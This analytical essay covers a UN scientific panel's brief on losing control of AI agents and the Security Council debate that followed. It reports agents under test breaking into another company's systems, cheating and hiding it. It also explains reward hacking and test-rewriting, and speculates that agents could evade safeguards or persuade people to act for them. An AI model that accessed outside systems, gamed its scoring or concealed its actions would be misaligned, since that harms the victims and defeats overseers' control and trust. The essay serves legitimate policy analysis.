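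The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop a system that acts on its own. Whether the summer's events qualify depends on how "reliably" is interpreted, because people did stop the agents, but only after the agents had reached another company's computers. In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of "one possible route" to losing control, but does not claim that humans lost it. That is more careful than what Bengio told AFP.

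The argument relies on the three conditions Bengio listed: a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment. In the break-in, the agents did things their developers had not intended, had the skill to do so, and worked in an environment that failed to contain them. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the break-in would probably not have happened. An agent with a misaligned goal but little skill cannot achieve it, and a skilled agent can do only limited damage if it is contained.

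The members explained how training can produce misaligned goals. A system might find a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which is called "reward hacking", or interfere with the scoring itself, which is called "reward tampering". For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might hack the reward by writing code that works only on those tests, or tamper with it by rewriting the tests. Training that rewards only high scores can reinforce cheating and hiding it, even if nobody gave the system a hostile aim.

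The evidence of misalignment in this incident is uneven. OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity, so a break-in by them is less surprising than one by an agent built to book flights. The cheating and the attempt to hide it are better evidence, because no sensible developer would have asked for them. Bengio's remark in the United Nations release that the conditions came together "in a real system, not a laboratory" needs qualifying. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents reached them because OpenAI had failed to contain its own tests.

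All three conditions were present, and people still stopped the agents, so the conditions alone cannot be enough for a severe or lasting loss of control. The Panel's argument for that outcome needs a further step. Its members found that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it is doing, but they did not estimate how large this effect would be or how fast it would grow. The people who defend computer networks will also have better tools.

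The Panel says that safeguards are not keeping pace. It does not say whether today's safeguards would still work against agents able to understand and evade them. The second point is more worrying. Engineers can study a collapse and build the next bridge better because a bridge does not search for flaws in its own design. If an agent can study its own safeguards, their success last year is much weaker evidence that they will work next year.

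The same reasoning does not show that control will fail. The members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and they separated the facts of the incident from their discussion of what more capable agents might do.

### Extinction as an open question

According to the passages of the brief that Tucker and colleagues quote, some experts consider "human marginalisation or extinction plausible", others dismiss such scenarios as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists. Marginalisation presumably means that people survive but no longer decide much.

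The Panel's members warned about loss of control themselves but attributed the fear of extinction to "some experts". The Advisory Body had also attributed that fear to others in 2024, but had paired it with hopes of boundless benefits. The Panel paired it with the view that extinction is very unlikely, which better reflects what researchers disagree about.

Tucker and colleagues object even to this. They call it a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern, and they would rather not base the case for action on a contested story about catastrophe. They are right that "no reliable estimate" is vague, since it is equally true of a negligible chance and a large one. But it does not favour their opponents, because a cautious minister could cite it as a reason to act early and a sceptical one as a reason to wait.

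### Options without recommendations

States had barred the Panel from prescribing policy, and the brief contains no recommendations. The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and offered these approaches as options. They also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This came close to recommending a shared system for reporting incidents, since a reader who accepts the observation will probably want one.

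In the press release, Qinghua Lu, the Panel's Australian member and an expert in AI engineering, was more direct. She pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in other fields, but said they might not be enough for agents that are hard to monitor. "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", she said, to cover both the AI and the system around it. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's news service, presented the brief as a call for action. It also reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling, but the release had described "the traditional model of safeguarding" as unravelling, which is much broader and vaguer.

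The release also raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns "collective security", and not only how companies are run. At the UN, that phrase means the principle that states treat a threat to one of them as the concern of all, which the Security Council is mainly responsible for applying. The members reasoned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. The summer's incident is direct evidence only of spread across organisations, since Xinhua describes both OpenAI and Hugging Face as American companies. Bengio took the warning to the Council two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

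### A machine's failure or a company's

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson published their criticism on 6 October. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body. They agree that a detailed study of such incidents is valuable, but they ask why the Panel took up this one first and treated it as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They consider it "a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct" that happened to involve an agent. They don't think the system malfunctioned, because in their view harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak.

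The Panel accepts much of this. According to the United Nations release, the "immediate lesson" is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel's third condition, an environment that allows the harm, is close to the critics' explanation, and the shortcuts they describe resemble what the Panel calls reward hacking. The two sides disagree about what matters most. The Panel worries more that agents may pick up their own goals from the way developers now train them, while the critics insist that a company chose the goal, the training and the environment. The two concerns are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that is also misaligned.

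The choice of case matters less than the critics suggest. A single striking incident is enough to show that agents misbehave, though not how often, and the panel's members also drew on wider research. The critics write that the pattern extends across the leading AI companies. If so, the incident was reasonably representative, whatever caused it.

The harder question is whether ordinary security would contain a much more capable agent. If it would, the problem is mostly careless companies, which governments have long experience of handling. At a meeting at UN headquarters that September, before the critics' article appeared, Bengio had argued against relying on security. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through our defences.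 He added that a system could persuade a person to act on its behalf, without having to defeat any technical barrier.

"Almost certain" is much stronger than the Panel's published summary, and it depends on a forecast that progress will continue. But even if the critics' account of the summer is entirely correct, a government cannot use it to predict what will happen when agents are better and security has only reached the level it should have had in 2026.

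### Words for what machines do

The panel's members expected complaints about their language, so they included a note explaining that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. They added that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment.

Tucker and colleagues reply that the members did not stick to this. They cite a passage that likens the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, and another in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. They argue that what an agent writes while it works, or sends to other agents, is only plausible output given its training data and the text in front of it, so readers should not infer intentions from it.

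The critics seem right about "willingly". An observer can see an agent give up a reward, but not whether it did so willingly. The problem affects the evidence as well as the style, because the press release states that training can lead agents to "knowingly" violate safety instructions. If the main sign that an agent knew is what it wrote at the time, the finding is only as reliable as that writing. Experiments that change the instructions or the monitoring and compare what agents do would be better evidence.

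The objection is much weaker against the warning itself. A program that conceals its activity is hard to supervise whether or not it has intentions, and the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same even if the agents had no minds. The critics also present it as well known that such systems "categorically" lack intentions, but philosophers have not agreed on this.

Their underlying worry is about responsibility, and Salvaggio (2026) had already raised it about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio compared official definitions of AI from 2019 onwards, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, and found that they increasingly left out the people who design and train these systems. The Panel's definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio did approve of one line in the report, which identifies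 design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

The September note about corporate choices partly addresses this criticism, whether or not the members intended it to. But it is a single note, and elsewhere in the brief the members used phrases such as "agent activity caused" in sentences that mention no company.

### Who should pay

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object to the brief's search for technical fixes. They would start with the law, because they think liability for corporate misbehaviour is already a sufficient reason to act.

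The members did discuss liability, and in a passage the critics quote, they called it an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. The difficulties they listed were working out what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. They also considered how liability, with help from insurers, could give companies a reason to prevent harm. The critics object largely to how much attention each topic received. The members wrote that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, and that safety therefore needs several layers. But by the critics' account, they then concentrated on alignment, technical controls and the design of the test environment.

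The critics have the better argument for incidents like the one in the summer. The company that ran the test and the company its agents broke into are both known, and OpenAI could presumably afford the damages. A court could decide the case without a theory of misalignment, and a costly judgment would give other companies a good reason to build safer test environments.

Liability becomes less useful as the possible harm grows. A company cannot pay more than everything it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not deter it further. After an irreversible loss of control, there might be nobody able to sue. These limits are a reason to add other safeguards while still using liability in the meantime.

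The critics also suspect the companies' motives. A company that presents its own security failure as startling behaviour by a machine looks less negligent, and its product looks more powerful. Tucker and colleagues accuse AI companies of this opportunism, including competitors that quickly announce similar problems of their own. The Panel has reason to be wary, because it relied partly on disclosures by the companies involved. But reporting a failure also invites investigation, and a company that expects to pay heavily for every report may make fewer of them. A government that wants both strict liability and the incident reporting found in aviation would have to decide how far a company's own report could count against it.

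The Panel's mandate kept it from making that decision for governments, but it was free to give liability more space.

### Funders, staff and co-chairs

The critics' remaining complaint is that the Panel itself is opaque. Its members have disclosed a fair amount about how they produced the July report. They held more than 60 online meetings, three United Nations University staff helped with editing and drafting, and the donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But these disclosures do not show which members wrote the brief or who disagreed with what.

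Four days after the release, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. It is unclear which way such ties would bias the brief. A donor who had financed OpenAI might want a gentle account of its failures but, on the critics' theory, might also be content with one that makes its agents look formidable.

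Bengio has a different kind of interest, because a finding that current training methods can produce misaligned agents strengthens the case for the safer systems his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build. LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times. The money does not necessarily explain his belief, since he was calling for international red lines in 2024, the year before he founded LawZero. But his interest is a good reason for the Panel to publish how it chose its first subject and what part he played as co-chair.

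The members can easily do so. They issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates on the same page, with earlier versions listed below. At the end of September, the version from the 21st was still current. When a revision appears, readers will be able to check whether it keeps the word "willingly" and whether it says more about liability.

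## Yoshua Bengio and company heads at the Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, two days after the Scientific Panel published its brief on losing control of AI agents, the Security Council met to discuss the same danger. Yoshua Bengio told its members that loss of control was one of three global threats from AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke after him, and one of them said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. The United States ruled out global governance of AI, while China asked for it. No UN text warning of loss of control seems to have followed by early December.

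### France's case for the Council

France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Security Council Report described it as the Council's first meeting focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The Council's formal meetings on AI since 2023 had covered the subject in general. The Council had also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

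In 2023 Russia had doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and Brazil had preferred the General Assembly, so France needed a reason to raise the subject there. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to "dual-use" expertise, meaning knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Council already treats the spread of chemical and biological weapons as a threat to peace, so a technology that spreads the know-how would also fall within its responsibilities.

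That is a sound argument for a meeting about misuse, but a much weaker one for a meeting about loss of control, the subject that made this meeting new, because an agent can escape its developers without any terrorist being involved. To bring that danger within the Council's remit, France also needed to show that one country's runaway agent could harm another country. Australia provided an example the same day, when its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, which involved two American companies, this one affected a foreign government. Calling it a threat to international peace would be an exaggeration, but a similar intrusion into a military network could be one if the victim mistook it for an attack by a rival state.

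Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, whose country is an elected member, made the broader claim that any technology affecting "war-fighting, sovereignty, and geopolitical stability" was squarely the Council's concern, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Taken literally, that would include railways and telephones. He was more persuasive when he argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before it organised collective defences. The Council mostly deals with wars that have already begun, and acting that late would be useless if the disaster were irreversible.

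### Bengio on the race

Bengio began with the summer's break-ins and said that a person who did what the AI agents had done would have committed crimes. He knew that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour.

He then named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the global threats, the same three he had described to the Council in 2025. That year he had introduced the risk to humanity with "I believe" and asked governments to plan for it even if it was unlikely. This time he called the dangers "real and imminent", while conceding that the future was uncertain and debated. He did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and came closest when he accused a handful of companies and countries of taking reckless risks with "humanity's fate".

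He was sharpest about the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, but the result of decisions the companies had made. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he replied that they could.

Bengio is right that nothing forces a company to train its next model, but a company has little to gain by stopping alone. If its rivals continue, their systems are as dangerous as before, and the cautious company has less influence over what happens next. Bengio called it a race in which everyone loses, and this is why such races are hard to leave. He seems to have accepted this, because he immediately added that nobody should count on the companies to slow down. He then proposed rules that would bind them all.

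### Proof, licences and insurance

Bengio's starting point was a collective agreement that nobody, whether a person, a company or a country, should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He then described what governments should require:

- Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and also that it is safe to deploy.
- Frontier AI would need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.
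- Developers would have to carry liability insurance.
- They would monitor and report every security incident, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
- International agreements would guarantee technical work on AI that is safe by design.

The demand for proof before training is the most far-reaching of these. Most product rules apply when something goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a check only at release might well have missed them.

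Nobody yet knows how to supply the proof. The Panel had written in July that there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow instructions. If regulators insisted on a guarantee, they would in effect stop frontier development until the science improved, although Bengio never used the word "pause". If they accepted good evidence instead, most of the argument would be about how much evidence is enough and who judges it.

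An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurance, like liability, is limited when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, so protection against loss of control would have to come mostly from the licence.

Near the end, Bengio spoke of a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who want the same things for their children. He presumably chose those cities because any agreement on frontier AI would mean little without China and the United States.

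### What the company heads asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. OpenAI's agents had caused the summer's best-known incident, and Hugging Face was the victim. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the real systems of outside companies during similar tests.

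Altman came surprisingly close to Bengio on the central point. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. By that standard, OpenAI arguably should not have run its summer tests the way it did. Bengio wanted independent experts to judge the evidence. Altman, as Xinhua reports the speech, did not say who should judge it, and if the developer does, the rule is little more than a promise to be careful.

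Altman also wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share news of vulnerabilities. He told the Council that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

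Amodei gave the bluntest warning of the three executives. He said he believed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, Reuters reported. The two main risks he named were misuse, especially for biological weapons, and AI that improves faster than its developers can control it. Three years earlier, his co-founder Jack Clark had told the council about misuse and unpredictable faults, but had not gone nearly as far.

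Amodei's proposals went from easy to hard, starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments have already renounced these weapons in a 1972 treaty, so the ban would require little of them. That treaty has no inspection system, however. To avoid the same gap, Amodei next proposed methods for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify others of AI incidents that matter for global security.

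Delangue disagreed with the others about the nature of the problem. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers might have better tools than defenders, and a few companies or countries might have far better ones than everyone else. He warned against fear-based stories and said that science-fiction imagery and humanlike descriptions of AI should not drive decisions. He was the only speaker whose company had been attacked, yet he was the least willing to treat AI as a menace in itself. He may have found the incident less mysterious because he saw it up close. He may also have had a business reason, since Hugging Face is an open-source platform and alarm about runaway AI tends to make governments suspicious of openly shared models.

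His most specific request was for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Hugging Face's timeline of the break-in lists about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc. With such records, outside researchers could check whether an agent had hidden its cheating, and other companies could look for the same pattern in their own systems. Attackers might also learn from the records which weaknesses the agent had found, so somebody would have to decide when to release them.

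### Where the scientist and the companies part

All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. This is the least contested idea in the debate, perhaps because it helps anyone a future incident might harm and does not stop anyone from building AI systems. Bengio, Altman and Amodei also agreed that developers might lose control of their systems and that countries should act together to prevent it. Diplomats could no longer say, as they could in 2024, that the industry's representative in the chamber saw no evidence of existential risk.

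Bengio and the executives differed over compulsion. In Xinhua's account, none of the executives asked for licences or compulsory insurance. The standards that Altman and Amodei wanted could become the basis of a licence, but they could also remain voluntary, so that a company could fail to meet them and still carry on. Bengio's rules would put the burden of proof on the developer and give somebody else the power to refuse.

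Commercial interest does not obviously explain why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask for licences. Critics of regulation usually say that licences protect rich incumbents from smaller rivals, which would have given both companies a reason to ask for them. The heads may have thought licences unrealistic with the United States present, or may not have wanted them.

Bengio and Delangue both disliked concentrated power but drew opposite conclusions. Delangue wanted more open-source AI, to spread capabilities and control among more people. Bengio's scheme would first require a developer to prove that a system was safe, which is harder for a model that strangers can download and alter.

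### In what capacity Bengio spoke

Bengio co-chairs a panel whose work must be "non-prescriptive", but he recommended licences, insurance and treaties to the Security Council. In the text he published, he does not say in what capacity he was speaking or mention the Panel or its brief, and he uses "I" throughout. His remark that he is working on AI that stays under human control presumably refers to his non-profit, LawZero.

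The day before the meeting, a French official announcing the speakers for the organisers named Bengio first and identified him by his role on the Panel, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), which calls him its vice-chair. Reuters and Xinhua called him co-chair. In 2025, before the Panel had any members, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had listed him as a professor in Montréal and co-president of LawZero. Most likely, France invited Bengio as the Panel's co-chair and he spoke for himself.

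The main reports of the meeting record no objection from a government or another Panel member. Perhaps there was nothing to object to, since states wrote the restriction for the Panel's work and it need not stop a member from having opinions. Still, Maria Ressa had told reporters in July when she was stepping outside her role as co-chair, and Bengio gave the Council no such signal. He had also said in July that truth suffers when mixed with preferences. In this speech he went from documented incidents to compulsory insurance within a few minutes, and a delegate could easily have mistaken the insurance proposal for a finding of the Panel's forty scientists. Governments that already distrust the Panel might use that against its reports.

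### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States. He said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. He also warned that international dialogue, in the Council and elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An American representative had rejected centralised control of AI in similar terms a year earlier, so the US position on this point had not changed after the summer's incidents.

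Kratsios did not refuse to talk, and the Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the main developments of that week. The United States was therefore willing to negotiate with its chief rival on the subject that all four briefers had stressed, but outside the UN. There is no sign that the speeches led to the deal, which the two governments could hardly have worked out in the days around a single meeting.

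There is a reasonable case for the American position, because the country in the lead has the most to lose from common limits and cannot currently check whether others are observing them. But this is mainly a reason to develop ways of checking, as Bengio and Amodei both wanted, and it would not justify rejecting global rules permanently.

### China and the other members

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries and a widely agreed global framework soon, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also criticised "small circles" that shut others out of technology and force them to take sides. He was clearly thinking of the United States, and The News International reports that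 he accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

Most of this is about access and power. Fu came nearest to Bengio's subject when he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "inherent and derived" risks. Inherent risks are presumably those that come from the technology itself rather than its users, which would include loss of control. His demand that humans keep the final decision came in a passage about military AI. China's ambassador had been more vivid in 2023, when he compared AI to a wild horse. So a government can strongly support global governance of AI without being especially worried that AI will escape control.

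Fu also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China had proposed. He described it as the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI. If it grows, states may have to decide whether to cooperate on AI mainly through it or through the United Nations.

Shang and Tan also report the positions of France, Britain and Russia. Barrot, speaking for France, said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. That is close to a demand for slower development, and stronger than anything in the concept notes for the 2023 and 2025 meetings. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, companies are transparent and countries are better prepared for accidents.

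Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that reducing the risks meant, first of all, keeping human control over what AI does. But he said each state should decide on those controls domestically, and that international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia was thus closer to the United States than to China on who should make the rules. Either Russia or the United States could have vetoed any Council text creating international controls.

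Liberia's ambassador wanted neither too much regulation nor too little, particularly where AI is connected with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Some of those speakers may have been asking for computing power rather than warning of danger, and the UN's summary lists fair access alongside control and accountability.

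### Guterres and "existential threats"

In July 2023, António Guterres attributed the warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" to AI's creators. On 16 September 2026, before the Council met, he used the researchers' language himself, telling reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026).

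His list puts AI alongside inequality, which suggests that he was using "existential" loosely. Inequality ruins lives and may bring down governments, but hardly anyone thinks it will kill everybody. He added the word "runaway", which refers to AI that has escaped control, not AI that criminals misuse.

He also applied Bengio's point about the race to countries, saying that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few of them took part and that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

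Six days later, in his last address to the Assembly, the Secretary-General urged rivals to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as they had after the Second World War. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the danger was not technology but technology without accountability. He asked the leading countries to share information on new safety risks and to cooperate on testing. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he wanted them to create the conditions for "responsible pacing of AI". The next day, Bengio told the Council he was encouraged by what the Secretary-General had said that week.

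### The search for a text

No Council resolution or statement, Assembly resolution or committee text from October to early December 2026 appears to use the phrase "loss of control" about AI in general, and no government seems to have publicly proposed a text that does. The year's record is still incomplete because the Assembly adopts many of its resolutions in December, including the one on military AI on 24 December 2024, and diplomats may negotiate a draft for weeks before outsiders see it.

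A Council statement would have been hard to get in any case, because all 15 members have to agree to it. On 11 September they were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism. They agree far more on terrorism than on AI, but Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that even those talks had been tense, partly over wording about new technology.

The Council instead returned to the use of machines as weapons. A debate on 29 October covered cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks on shipping, Global Issues reported that day. On 24 November, the Council discussed conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, and Global Issues introduced that debate by citing AI targeting, drones and disinformation.

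Guterres opened the November debate by asking for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Altman and Amodei had asked the Council for much the same standards in September, but he probably did not get the idea from them, because he had already called for common standards and testing methods in Geneva in July. He also said that makers of AI should be as accountable as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Bengio had used the same three examples, but the comparison is so common that this is only weak evidence that Guterres took it from him.

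Guterres discussed particular dangers to peace, starting with AI on the battlefield and then falsehoods. He called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe because he was worried about what states might hand over to machines, not about machines escaping.

The members made similar points in their speeches. India asked for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Fu repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The Geneva weapons talks had produced a negotiated text three days earlier, but it concerns human control over weapons.

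Guterres's framework is therefore the closest thing to a new process. He first proposed it to the Assembly on 22 September, the day before the Council met, so it cannot have resulted from Bengio's speech or the company heads' requests. He cannot put a draft resolution to the Assembly himself, and his term ends on 31 December, so states will have nothing to negotiate unless a government takes up the proposal.
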